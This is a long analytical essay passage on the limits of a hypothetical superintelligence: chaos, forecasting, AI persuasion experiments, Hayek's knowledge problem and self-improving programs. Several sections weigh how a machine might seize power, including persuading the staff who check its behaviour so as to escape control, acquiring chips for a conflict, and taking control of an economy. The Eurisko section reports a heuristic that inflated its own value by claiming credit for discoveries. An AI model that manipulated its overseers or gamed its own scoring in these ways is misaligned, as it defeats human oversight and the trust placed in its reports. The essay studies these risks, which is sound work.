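One commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argued that chaos makes a system easier to steer, because a tiny push can have enormous effects. If disturbances double every 1.5 days, a push becomes about a thousand times larger in 15 days. But measurement errors grow just as fast, so a machine can choose the result only if the push is larger than the errors. To steer for longer, it has to keep measuring and correcting, as a person does when balancing a broom on one hand. To do this with the weather, it would need instruments and some means of pushing the air across large parts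 of the world, and opponents could interfere with both. Another commenter noted that opponents who react quickly can cancel the effect of a push, even if they are less intelligent than the machine.

A machine could also choose plans that work whatever happens. Farmers irrigate their fields without knowing when the next drought will come, and an army can train and equip itself to fight in any weather. Because such plans exist, chaos alone would not stop a machine from defeating people. But these plans succeed because of reserves and equipment rather than foresight, and a human opponent can prepare in the same way. The more a machine has to rely on them, the less it gains from better information.

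A small lead in forecasting can still be valuable. In June 1944, Allied forecasters had weather reports from the Atlantic that the Germans lacked, and they predicted a short break in the storms less than two days ahead. The Allies landed in Normandy during that break, while German commanders thought the weather was too bad for an invasion. But the forecast only helped the Allies choose the day, and they could use it only because they had thousands of ships ready to sail.

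Such a lead would be harder to keep today. Anyone can download Pangu-Weather's trained weights and the decades of weather data that these models learn from, and running a forecast takes little computing power. A machine could probably stay far ahead of its opponents in forecasting only if it had observations they could not obtain.

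## Predicting and persuading people

A struggle for power would depend mostly on people. To win one, a machine would need to predict what voters, soldiers and officials will do, and change some of their minds. Physicists know the laws that govern the atmosphere, but chaos still limits weather forecasts. Nobody has comparable laws of human behaviour, though a machine could read far more about people than any politician or general can.

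### Six predictions about 4,242 families

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well researchers could predict individual lives from rich data. The data came from a study of children born in large American cities around the year 2000, mostly to unmarried parents. Salganik and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*, offered researchers 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. The task was to predict six outcomes at age 15:

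- the child's school grades,
- the child's "grit", or perseverance,
- the family's material hardship, such as going without food,
- eviction from the family's home,
- a layoff of the child's main caregiver,
- the caregiver's participation in job training.

The 160 teams saw the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers scored their predictions for families whose outcomes the teams had not seen. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, some teams built models from social theory and earlier research, while others started with many variables.

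The score, R², is 0 for a model that predicts the average for every family and 1 for a perfect one. The best models scored about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is about 11 per cent smaller than from guessing the average each time, while at 0.05 it is only 2.5 per cent smaller.

A simple model with four variables did almost as well. It used the mother's education, race and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. Thousands of extra variables and modern machine learning therefore added little. The size of the errors depended more on which family the teams were predicting than on the method they used.

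### Irreducible error and missing data

These low scores do not show that the lives were unpredictable in principle. A model's average squared error has two parts:

E[(*y* − *f*(*x*))²] = E[Var(*y* | *x*)] + E[(E[*y* | *x*] − *f*(*x*))²].

Here *x* is the data on a family, *y* is what happened and *f*(*x*) is the prediction. The first part is the variation in outcomes among families with identical data. The second is the gap between the prediction and the best possible prediction from the same data. Better methods and more families reduce only the second part, which may have been large in the Challenge. The teams had six times as many variables as families to learn from, so many of the patterns they found would have been coincidences.

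Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the study to find out what the data had missed (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). They traced part of the error to events after the survey, and part to things the survey had left out or recorded imprecisely. They thought similar problems would affect many other predictions about people's lives.

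Only some of this error is irreducible. Suppose a parent loses a job because a factory closes. A survey of families would not predict this, but a machine that also had the factory's accounts might. But no data available when the child was nine could have predicted a job loss after a car crash five years later. The Challenge does not show how much of the error was of each kind.

Other kinds of data can greatly improve some predictions. *Large language models predict cognition and education* describes an analysis of childhood essays by people born in Britain in 1958. Language models used the essays to predict cognitive ability and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did, or better. Layoffs and evictions may be harder to predict, however, because they can follow from a single event, while ability and schooling are fairly stable.

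A machine seeking power would not always need to predict individuals. An insurer cannot tell which houses will burn down but knows roughly how many will, and a political campaign can plan using similar estimates about voters. Humans already make such estimates with polls and statistics, so a machine would gain most where the result depends on a few people, such as the officers who decide whether to join a coup. But irreducible error is likely to be largest in those cases.

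### A prediction about the limits of AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor based a forecast about AI on this reasoning in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argued that human limitations let machines far outperform people in only a few real-world mental tasks, as they have in chess. In many others, they argued, irreducible error is high and people already perform close to the limit.

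"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

The restriction to self-interest matters. Narayanan and Kapoor criticised earlier tests in which people only had to say whether they believed a claim or, at most, donate a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity voluntarily, so such tests reveal little about whether a machine could talk someone into a dangerous act. The essay left both predictions somewhat vague because it did not settle how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as impatience or poorly judged confidence.

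The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* listed the essay's claims about forecasting and persuasion among predictions that events had disproved or soon would. The evidence from 2026 is less clear-cut.

### AI against human forecasters

An AI forecaster usually consists of a language model and a program that guides its research. In a test described in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a system from the company FutureSearch estimated the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three subordinate agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it answered 7 per cent.

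Researchers often grade such forecasts with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

In 2025 AI systems still trailed the best human forecasters. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, Lu (2025) tested language models on 464 questions. The best models appeared to beat the human crowd but did significantly worse than superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. On ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing test, the best language model in October 2025 had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better).

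By July 2026 that gap had closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. The difference between its accuracy and the superforecasters' could easily be due to chance. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and similar websites. The institute said the results were more consistent with parity than with a lead.

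Two months later, on 5 September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a public seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Humans came third and fourth. The placings don't show a wide margin, and one season has few enough questions for luck to matter. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, likened such tournaments to exhibition matches.

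Neither result tests AI against the opponents that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute also warned that its own comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

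Professional teams have beaten bots in direct contests. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) summarises four quarterly matches on Metaculus, a forecasting website, between a team of professionals and a team of the best bots. The professionals won all four, by 11, 9, 18 and 20 points on the site's scoring system, although chance could explain the 9-point win. The last match covered the second quarter of 2025, so it predates the systems that reached parity on ForecastBench. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models would pass its professionals by mid-2027.

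Some of the apparent skill may also come from other forecasters, because ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price for many questions. Good Judgment pointed out that one earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked 527 human and machine entrants as of August 2026. Among those with enough settled market questions to test, 442 did worse than the price they had seen. None reliably did better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

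Traders report larger gains. According to Hindustan Times, a developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This is consistent with Dominus, because a trader can choose to bet only where the price looks wrong, while ForecastBench scores every question. But the developer's return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, so it is an extreme case. FutureSearch gained 6 per cent in about three months on a portfolio of $100,000.

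The forecasting half of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far, but by a smaller margin than in 2025. An AI system would refute it by clearly beating a current team of professional forecasters who were free to use AI tools. That would be a demanding test, because the tools help people too. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which an assistant based on the older model GPT-4 Turbo made human forecasters 24 to 28 per cent more accurate.

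### How far a better forecaster could go

Parity with people in 2026 would mean little if AI continued to improve. How far AI can surpass people depends on how close they already are to irreducible error, and the past record is a reason for caution before assuming they have reached it. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead. Someone who had studied only ordinary forecasters might have mistaken their level for the limit.

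Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* tries to estimate how much the best possible AI could add to forecasting. It considers events that will happen but that the market rates at 50 per cent. Three rough comparisons, including one based on the gap between human and machine chess players, imply that the AI would rate such events at 54, 56 or 62 per cent on average. The essay presents these figures as guesses, and some rely on rough conversions between scoring systems.

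An average of only 54 per cent can still reflect a useful advantage. Suppose the AI rates half of these even-odds events at 64 per cent and half at 36 per cent, and events happen as often as it expects. It then gives the actual outcome an average probability of 54 per cent, because 0.64² + 0.36² is about 0.54. If it picks the likelier side each time, it is right in 64 cases out of 100, while someone following the market is right in 50. For the highest estimate, the same calculation gives about 75 correct out of 100.

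A general who was right about 64 of 100 such decisions would have a large advantage over one who was right about 50, if the decisions mattered equally and the opponent could not copy the forecasts. That advantage still might not be decisive, because 36 decisions would go wrong, and one of them could ruin a plan that needs secrecy.

Planning also requires conditional forecasts, which are harder. A general, for example, needs to know what the enemy will do if the army advances and what it will do if the army waits. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the essay thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a planner. If governments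 tend to mobilise when war is already likely, war will often follow mobilisation even if mobilising does not cause it.

AI systems can practise forecasting on past events in a way that people cannot. Developers can give a model only the information available before an event, compare its forecast with the result, then change the instructions and try again. This could partly make up for the slow feedback in politics, where there is no equivalent to the millions of practice games a chess engine can play. The method works only if the model does not already know the result. *AI forecasting in 2026* questions several claims that AI has matched superforecasters, because later information may have leaked into such tests.

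### AI against human persuaders

The evidence for a machine advantage is much stronger in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a human or an AI without knowing which, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

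The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points more than the control conversations did. They beat every group of humans.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | issues known 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
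| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 16 hours of paid research, 7 hours of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had helped to choose the issues and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI, saw its instructions and looked at what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. They improved slightly, but this could be due to chance. No individual in any group had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

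The AI's advantage came largely from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of such claims predicted persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when a partner's claims were false.

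*Tetlock Among the Machines* explains AI's success in forecasting in a similar way. Its author thinks that AI has worse judgement than people, but can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. In both tasks, AI gains at least as much from handling more information per minute as from understanding people better.

A fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

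In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Of those who had discussed policies, 2,782 rated them again, typically ten months after the conversation. In this group the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The AI still led by 1.5 points. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

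### Acting against one's own interest

These experiments do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion as they worded it. People give up nothing by changing an opinion about policy, and a voluntary gift of up to £1 is a smaller version of the £20 test that Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected. Hackenburg and his colleagues acknowledged that AI might perform differently when more is at stake.

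But the results weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. If trained people were close to the limit of persuasion, no machine could have beaten world champions by such a margin, even on questions where people lose nothing by changing their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the debaters lacked the teams and tools that the prediction allows. Persuaders could not copy and paste, or type while waiting for an answer. A team with a library of prepared paragraphs could have sent far more facts per minute, and the restricted AI's results suggest that this might have closed much of the gap.

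Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have made that reply. As of September 2026, none of the titles in *At a glance*, their list of their most important essays, concerned the new results in forecasting or persuasion. Narayanan repeated his general view in a July interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. He said that many bottlenecks separate greater capability from large effects on society and will take decades to overcome.

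### From persuasion to power

A modest advantage in persuasion could matter a great deal in a close vote. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with humans. If ten committee members oppose a proposal and each decides independently after one conversation, a persuader with a 48 per cent chance of changing each member's mind would win over at least six about 33 per cent of the time. With a 30 per cent chance, which is typical of the human persuaders, this would happen about 5 per cent of the time.

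The committee would have to vote soon, since most of the effect fades within months. It would also have to hear only one side. Opponents using a similar AI could cancel much of the advantage, unless the company that supplied the AI decided which positions it would argue for. Hackenburg and his colleagues thought such control could give suppliers considerable power even if everyone had equal access to their systems.

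The main obstacle to persuading a larger public is getting its attention. Talking to a million voters for 14 minutes each would take about 233,000 hours, or a year's work for about 130 people. An AI company could run all the conversations at once, but the voters would have to agree to take part. The participants in the experiments had signed up and were paid about £12 an hour. Hackenburg and his colleagues suggested that the number of people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is, and that repeated conversations might make the effects last.

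A machine trying to escape human control might need to persuade only a few people, such as the staff who check its behaviour. Hackenburg and his colleagues mention this danger, but their experiments provide little evidence of how large it is. Changing a stranger's view of a tax policy is much easier than getting an engineer to break the law or a soldier to disobey orders, and these people could also consult colleagues. But the machine could talk to them every day and might know a lot about each of them.

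Forecasts could help a superintelligence choose whom to approach, though the Fragile Families results are a reason not to expect much certainty about any one person. Its opponents could also use AI to prepare for what it might try. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Preseen co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky raised a related worry that Russia or China might have better forecasting systems.

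## Planning an economy from complete data

Chaos and irreducible error limit what a machine could predict even from excellent data. An older objection is that nobody can collect much of the data. Economists developed it in the socialist calculation debate, a dispute over whether a government could run an economy without markets. Ludwig von Mises started the debate in 1920 by arguing that without private ownership, factories and machines would have no market prices, so planners could not tell which way of making something wasted the fewest resources.

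Like the planners, a superintelligence that tried to make better decisions than everyone else might lack the facts it needed, even if it reasoned far better than the planners could.

### What a planner would need to know

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, accepted that a group of experts might be able to collect the best scientific knowledge. But he thought an economy depends just as much on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper earns a living by knowing which steamers will sail half empty. Someone else knows of an underused machine, or of surplus stock that could cover a shortage.

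This knowledge is dispersed among millions of people, and much of it is soon out of date. Official statistics lose it because they add together things that differ in location and quality. For example, a national total of unused lorries does not help a farmer find one nearby by Thursday.

Hayek answered that prices let people use one another's knowledge without anyone collecting it. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, so manufacturers use less of it or switch to substitutes, which become more expensive in turn. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, and hardly any of them need to know about the mine. Hayek allowed that a single mind with all the information might conceivably reach the same result, but he denied that any mind could ever have all the information.

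Later writers added that some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people cannot put it fully into words. For example, people who can ride a bicycle struggle to explain how. The term comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that people know more than they can tell. Hayek did not use it in 1945.

Other knowledge does not exist until people trade. Nobody knows how many customers will pay £4 for a new kind of bread until a baker tries to sell it. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) reads Hayek as claiming that markets are better at discovering, or even producing, new information of this sort. But Hayek's 1945 essay is mostly about how people adapt to changes such as a shortage of tin.

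### Lange's computer

Before 1945 the dispute had been largely about calculation. Economists had shown that a set of equations could describe a socialist economy with prices at which the supply of every good equals the demand. Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve thousands of these equations in practice. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could find the prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything in short supply and lowering the price of anything left unsold.

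Three decades later, Lange thought computers had made the reply much simpler. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he asked "so what's the trouble?" and proposed solving the equations on an electronic computer in less than a second. He described the market as an old-fashioned computing device that works slowly and often overshoots.

Lange accepted that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and that planners would still have to check their forecasts against what consumers bought, so he did not claim that computers could replace markets entirely. He was addressing the objection about calculation. Hayek's 1945 essay raised a different difficulty, that somebody has to supply the numbers for the equations.

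Some supporters of planning now accept this distinction. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), a paper that favours planning in quantities of goods instead of market prices, treats computation as a solved problem but calls the argument about knowledge "still very valid", because a planner with unlimited computing power might not know what to compute.

### The idle machine

Suppose a ministry wants 1,000 pumps a month from a factory with ten machines that can each make 100. One machine has stood idle since a customer cancelled an order. The manager reports only nine machines, because a spare protects him if another breaks down and he expects the ministry to raise his target if it learns about the tenth.

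The ministry's computer correctly calculates that nine machines can make 900 pumps, so it orders another machine, which isn't needed. A computer a million times faster would place the same order slightly sooner.

Closer monitoring would help only up to a point. An electricity meter could show that the tenth machine was not running, but not whether it was broken, waiting for a part or ready to use. If the manager knew about the meter, he could run the machine empty. *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* (Zou, 2025) lists truthful reporting and the gaming of measurements among the serious problems AI planning would face. Human Progress, a pro-free-market website, similarly warns that a planner's data become unreliable as people change their behaviour to avoid the system.

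A manager who owned the factory could rent the machine out, so he would have a reason to tell people about it. But a salaried manager in a private company may hide spare capacity from headquarters for the same reasons as the manager in the example. Markets reduce this problem but don't remove it, and any planning machine that relied on human subordinates would also have it.

Even honest managers may have too much to report. Suppose 30 machines are available and the value of each to a factory depends on which others it gets. To send a complete report in advance, the factory would have to value all 2^30 possible combinations, about a billion. If it could instead respond to provisional prices, it might only have to name the combination it wanted in each round.

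*Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (2013) proves that savings of this kind can be exponential. In some situations, a planner who receives one message from each person cannot feasibly find an efficient allocation, while people who exchange messages back and forth can. This supports Hayek's preference for markets over planning from a single set of reports. The result is less of an obstacle to an AI system that could hold millions of conversations at once and ask each manager only what it needed to know, although the manager with the idle machine could still lie to it.

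### Which knowledge AI can now collect

The most developed case that AI changes Hayek's argument comes from the economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*. They consider AI that could do all the mental work people can do, and identify three kinds of knowledge that such systems increasingly make available to a central decision-maker:

- Written knowledge that used to be hard to find, such as paper archives and operating records, which software can scan and search.
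- Tacit skills, which AI can learn from traces of people at work, including transcripts, eye movements and data from vehicles.
- Patterns that no person could feasibly have found, such as signs of fraud in huge numbers of payments.

An AI system might therefore find the idle machine without asking the manager. It could compare the factory's electricity use, orders and deliveries with those of a hundred similar factories and infer that one machine was spare. The manager would have to falsify all three sets of the factory's records consistently to hide the machine.

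Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also argue that AI removes a limit on how much information headquarters can handle. They model a company with *N* local managers, whose headquarters can process information about only *K* of the company's assets, such as shops. Once local knowledge can be transferred, central ownership is certain to produce more value than local ownership if

λ > (*N* / *K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1) / (*N* − 1)).

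Here λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α is the share of the uncoordinated return that the manager could get without headquarters. For a chain of 100 shops with an α of 0.2, λ has to be about 6 to guarantee that central ownership is better if headquarters can process only 20 shops, but just over 1.2 if it can process all 100.

The formula assumes that the knowledge can be transferred. If managers can't pass on what they know, the same model implies that local ownership is better, as Hayek would have expected. The model also doesn't account for managers who hide machines. And it implies that managers who don't own their shops have less reason to learn about the neighbourhood, so using AI to collect what people know today centrally could give them less reason to find out anything new.

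Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take their evidence mainly from American retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to instruct each shop when to mix dough, how much to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart connected its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each shop would stock. The four largest firms' share of American retailing rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent.

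These examples show that central control can work in a large organisation, even with computers far weaker than today's. But Walmart's planners can tell what a tin of soup is worth from what suppliers and competitors charge and what customers pay. A planner who replaced the whole market would lose those prices.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, but they do not argue for replacing the market. They worry that political power will become more concentrated too. They think some decisions will remain local, for example where events are too rare for AI to learn from or where a distant controller would react too slowly.

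In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on their paper, Goldfarb argues that the same technology could have the opposite effect. Much of a café chain's tacit knowledge is at headquarters, in areas such as marketing and supply. If AI made that knowledge available to everyone, the owner of a single café might no longer need the chain. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of a firm can support sweeping conclusions about Hayek and command economies.

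### The Hayekian reply

Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* answers Brynjolfsson and Hitzig more directly. In one of its examples, a bank manager meets a business owner who wants more time to repay a loan. She senses that the owner is hiding something, but could not list the cues she noticed. The essay argues that an AI trained on recordings of such meetings would have only the data somebody had thought to record, and would lack her experience of the community and her personal stake in the decision.

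This is the weaker part of the reply. The essay concedes that Polanyi considered driving a tacit skill and that cars now drive themselves. AI systems have since out-persuaded elite debaters, even though the systems had no stake in the outcome and communicated only by text message. Some local knowledge will be hard to record, but past failures to automate a skill are poor evidence that it will remain impossible to automate.

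The essay's argument about new knowledge is stronger. Sony's surveys had found no demand for a portable cassette player that could not record, but co-founder Akio Morita went ahead with the Walkman, which Sony launched in 1979. More surveys might not have helped, because people came to want a Walkman partly by seeing and using it. Lange had noticed that television makers likewise created the demand for their sets.

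A machine could get this knowledge as Morita did, by putting a product on sale and seeing who bought it. It might choose better products to try, or try many more at once. The Walkman shows that a planner cannot skip the trial, which takes as long as customers need to make up their minds, but it does not show that only people can be entrepreneurs. Computer simulations have not yet tested how much a central planner would lose here. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026), which compares central planning with planning by several independent centres, acknowledges that its experiment does not include a common problem of discovery.

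Planning also changes the economy that the planner is trying to model. If a ministry announces that it will take spare machines from factories, for example, managers will find better ways to hide them. AI may make such reactions harder to anticipate, because people can use it too. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention a similar problem even in an economy run entirely by machines, where each machine's decisions would add to the possibilities that the others have to consider.

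Some AI developers also accept Hayek's argument. According to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted by the blogger DBx (2026), the company Thinking Machines cited him in July 2026 to support the view that any centralised intelligence would have the same trouble gathering knowledge as a central planner. A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute essay, however, objected that it set too high a standard. The reader wrote that planning everything may be impossible, but that a state with much better sensors and language models could still plan far more than states do now, and do significant damage.

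### Gaining an advantage without running an economy

A single system that tried to decide for billions of people would be at a disadvantage, because they already know their own circumstances and can change their plans when they find out what the system is doing. But Hayek was comparing ways to run an economy, and a machine could gain power over people without running one.

Hayek's shipper knows almost nothing about the wider economy and still makes money by filling a few half-empty steamers. A machine that monitored every port could do the same with thousands of ships. It could also read prices, and so benefit from other traders' knowledge without having to collect it.

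The machine's profits per deal would probably shrink as it grew. If it bought much of the world's empty cargo space, shipowners would notice and charge more, and rivals would look for the same bargains. However rich it became, governments could freeze its accounts or seize its property.

A machine could still buy much of what it would need for a conflict with humans. A chip manufacturer can fill an order without knowing what the buyer intends, just as a user of tin can respond to its price without knowing that a mine has closed. The price system that coordinates billions of people would therefore also help supply a machine that opposed them, unless somebody recognised the danger and stopped the sales.

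Damaging an economy takes less knowledge than planning one. An attacker could stop the pump factory by cutting off its electricity, without knowing how many machines it had. Dispersed knowledge gives people some protection against such attacks. Hayek pointed out that goods keep flowing because one supplier steps in when another fails. After an attack, somebody would know of a spare generator or another route, and could use it without waiting for instructions.

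A machine that won control would not have to plan the economy afterwards either. Governments tax and police economies they could not plan, and a machine could let people keep trading while it took what it wanted. It would depend on their work until it had robots to replace them. Robots would not hide idle equipment to protect a bonus, but an AI manager with its own production target might still hide it.

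## Programs that rewrite themselves

Self-improvement, the last of the four proposed sources, could add to the other three. A program that rewrote its own code might make itself faster, better at solving problems and better at using data. Programmers have been trying to build such programs since the 1970s.

Recursive self-improvement requires a program that can improve its own code and also get better at finding improvements. An optimising compiler makes a programmer's code run faster. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, considered what happens when such a compiler processes its own code. The first pass might make it 20 per cent more efficient and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more passes nothing changes. The compiler is faster but still has only its original optimisation techniques, all of which it has already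 applied to itself.

### Eurisko

The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko around 1980 because his earlier program, AM, could not change its own heuristics. AM used about 250 heuristics to explore elementary mathematics and arrived at ideas such as prime numbers, but its results got worse as it moved away from the simple topics for which Lenat had written those heuristics.

Eurisko stored each heuristic as a record, with separate entries for when to use it, what to do and how much it was worth. It stored every other concept in the same form, so it could apply heuristics to other heuristics. One heuristic was, roughly, to create more specialised versions of anything that was usually worthless but occasionally very useful. Eurisko could apply this to a rule for designing warships, or to the heuristic itself.

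In 1981 Lenat entered Eurisko in a national tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction game in which each player spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet. Eurisko designed fleets, simulated battles between them and used the results to adjust its designs and heuristics. It settled on nearly a hundred ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, and won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again with a fleet that blew up its own damaged ships so they would not slow down the rest. Lenat stopped competing after the organisers threatened to end the tournament if he entered a third time.

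Lenat credited himself with about 60 per cent of the first victory and Eurisko with 40, and thought that neither could have won alone. After every 12 hours or so of computing, he had gone through the results, removed heuristics he thought were bad and raised the value of those he liked.

Eurisko needed this supervision partly because its heuristics could raise their own value without being useful. One new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible value. Lenat found that whenever the program made a valuable discovery, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. He eventually had to put some of the code where Eurisko could not change it.

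Eurisko produced useful results in a few other fields, such as circuit design, but its progress slowed instead of accelerating. Lenat and John Seely Brown later explained part of the problem. In AM, short pieces of code corresponded to simple mathematical ideas, so a small change to the code often produced another meaningful idea, but the same kind of change to a heuristic's code usually produces nonsense. Eurisko's separate entries helped, but the program still had little knowledge beyond what Lenat had put in. He concluded that a program needs a great deal of ordinary knowledge before it can learn much by itself, and in 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write that knowledge down by hand.

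### Rewriting only after a proof

Lenat judged for himself whether many of Eurisko's changes were good. In 2003 the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that would have to prove it. His Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, does its ordinary work while a second program searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its code, its surroundings and its goal. As *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains, the machine rewrites its code only once it has proved that the rewrite increases expected utility, which is the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols, it has to prove that

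E[*U* | switch now] > E[*U* | keep searching].

The value of waiting includes anything better that the machine might find later, so a machine that switches has also proved that waiting is not worthwhile. With such a proof, the machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the program that searches for proofs.

Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine, because the proofs it requires are infeasible. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programming assistant given a new tool for running tests. The tool sounds useful, but it may confuse the assistant, depending on how its language model was trained and what work it does. To prove that the tool will help, the machine would need axioms that describe all of this exactly.

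Finding the rewrite would also take too long. Yampolskiy counts Gödel machines among brute-force methods, which in principle consider every program up to some length. There are more than 10^240 possible programs of just 100 characters.

Logic adds further obstacles. By Rice's theorem, no method can determine for every possible program whether it has a given kind of behaviour, such as high intelligence, but a machine could reduce this problem by considering only rewrites that it can analyse. Löb's theorem is harder to avoid. Before handing over to a successor with the same rules of proof, a machine would ideally prove that whatever those rules prove is true, but no consistent system with enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs can prove this about itself.

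### Testing instead of proving

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test. It starts with one programming agent, which consists of a language model and the code around it. This code determines which tools the model can use and in what order it works. At first the agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The machine then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
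2. The parent studies the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds. On SWE-bench, a set of real faults in Python projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Many of the new features were simple, such as editing a few lines instead of replacing a whole file, or making several attempts at a task and having a second model choose the best one.

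Self-improvement accounted for part of the gain. When the original agent wrote all the changes, scores rose at first and then levelled off. Keeping an archive of earlier versions also helped. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, and a system that kept only its latest version would have had to build on the weaker one each time.

Choosing the best of 80 agents by score favours agents that were lucky. The best Polyglot agent solved 38 per cent of the 50 tasks used in the search but only 30.7 per cent of the full set. Still, much of the improvement was real, because it carried over to a language model not used in the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5 per cent.

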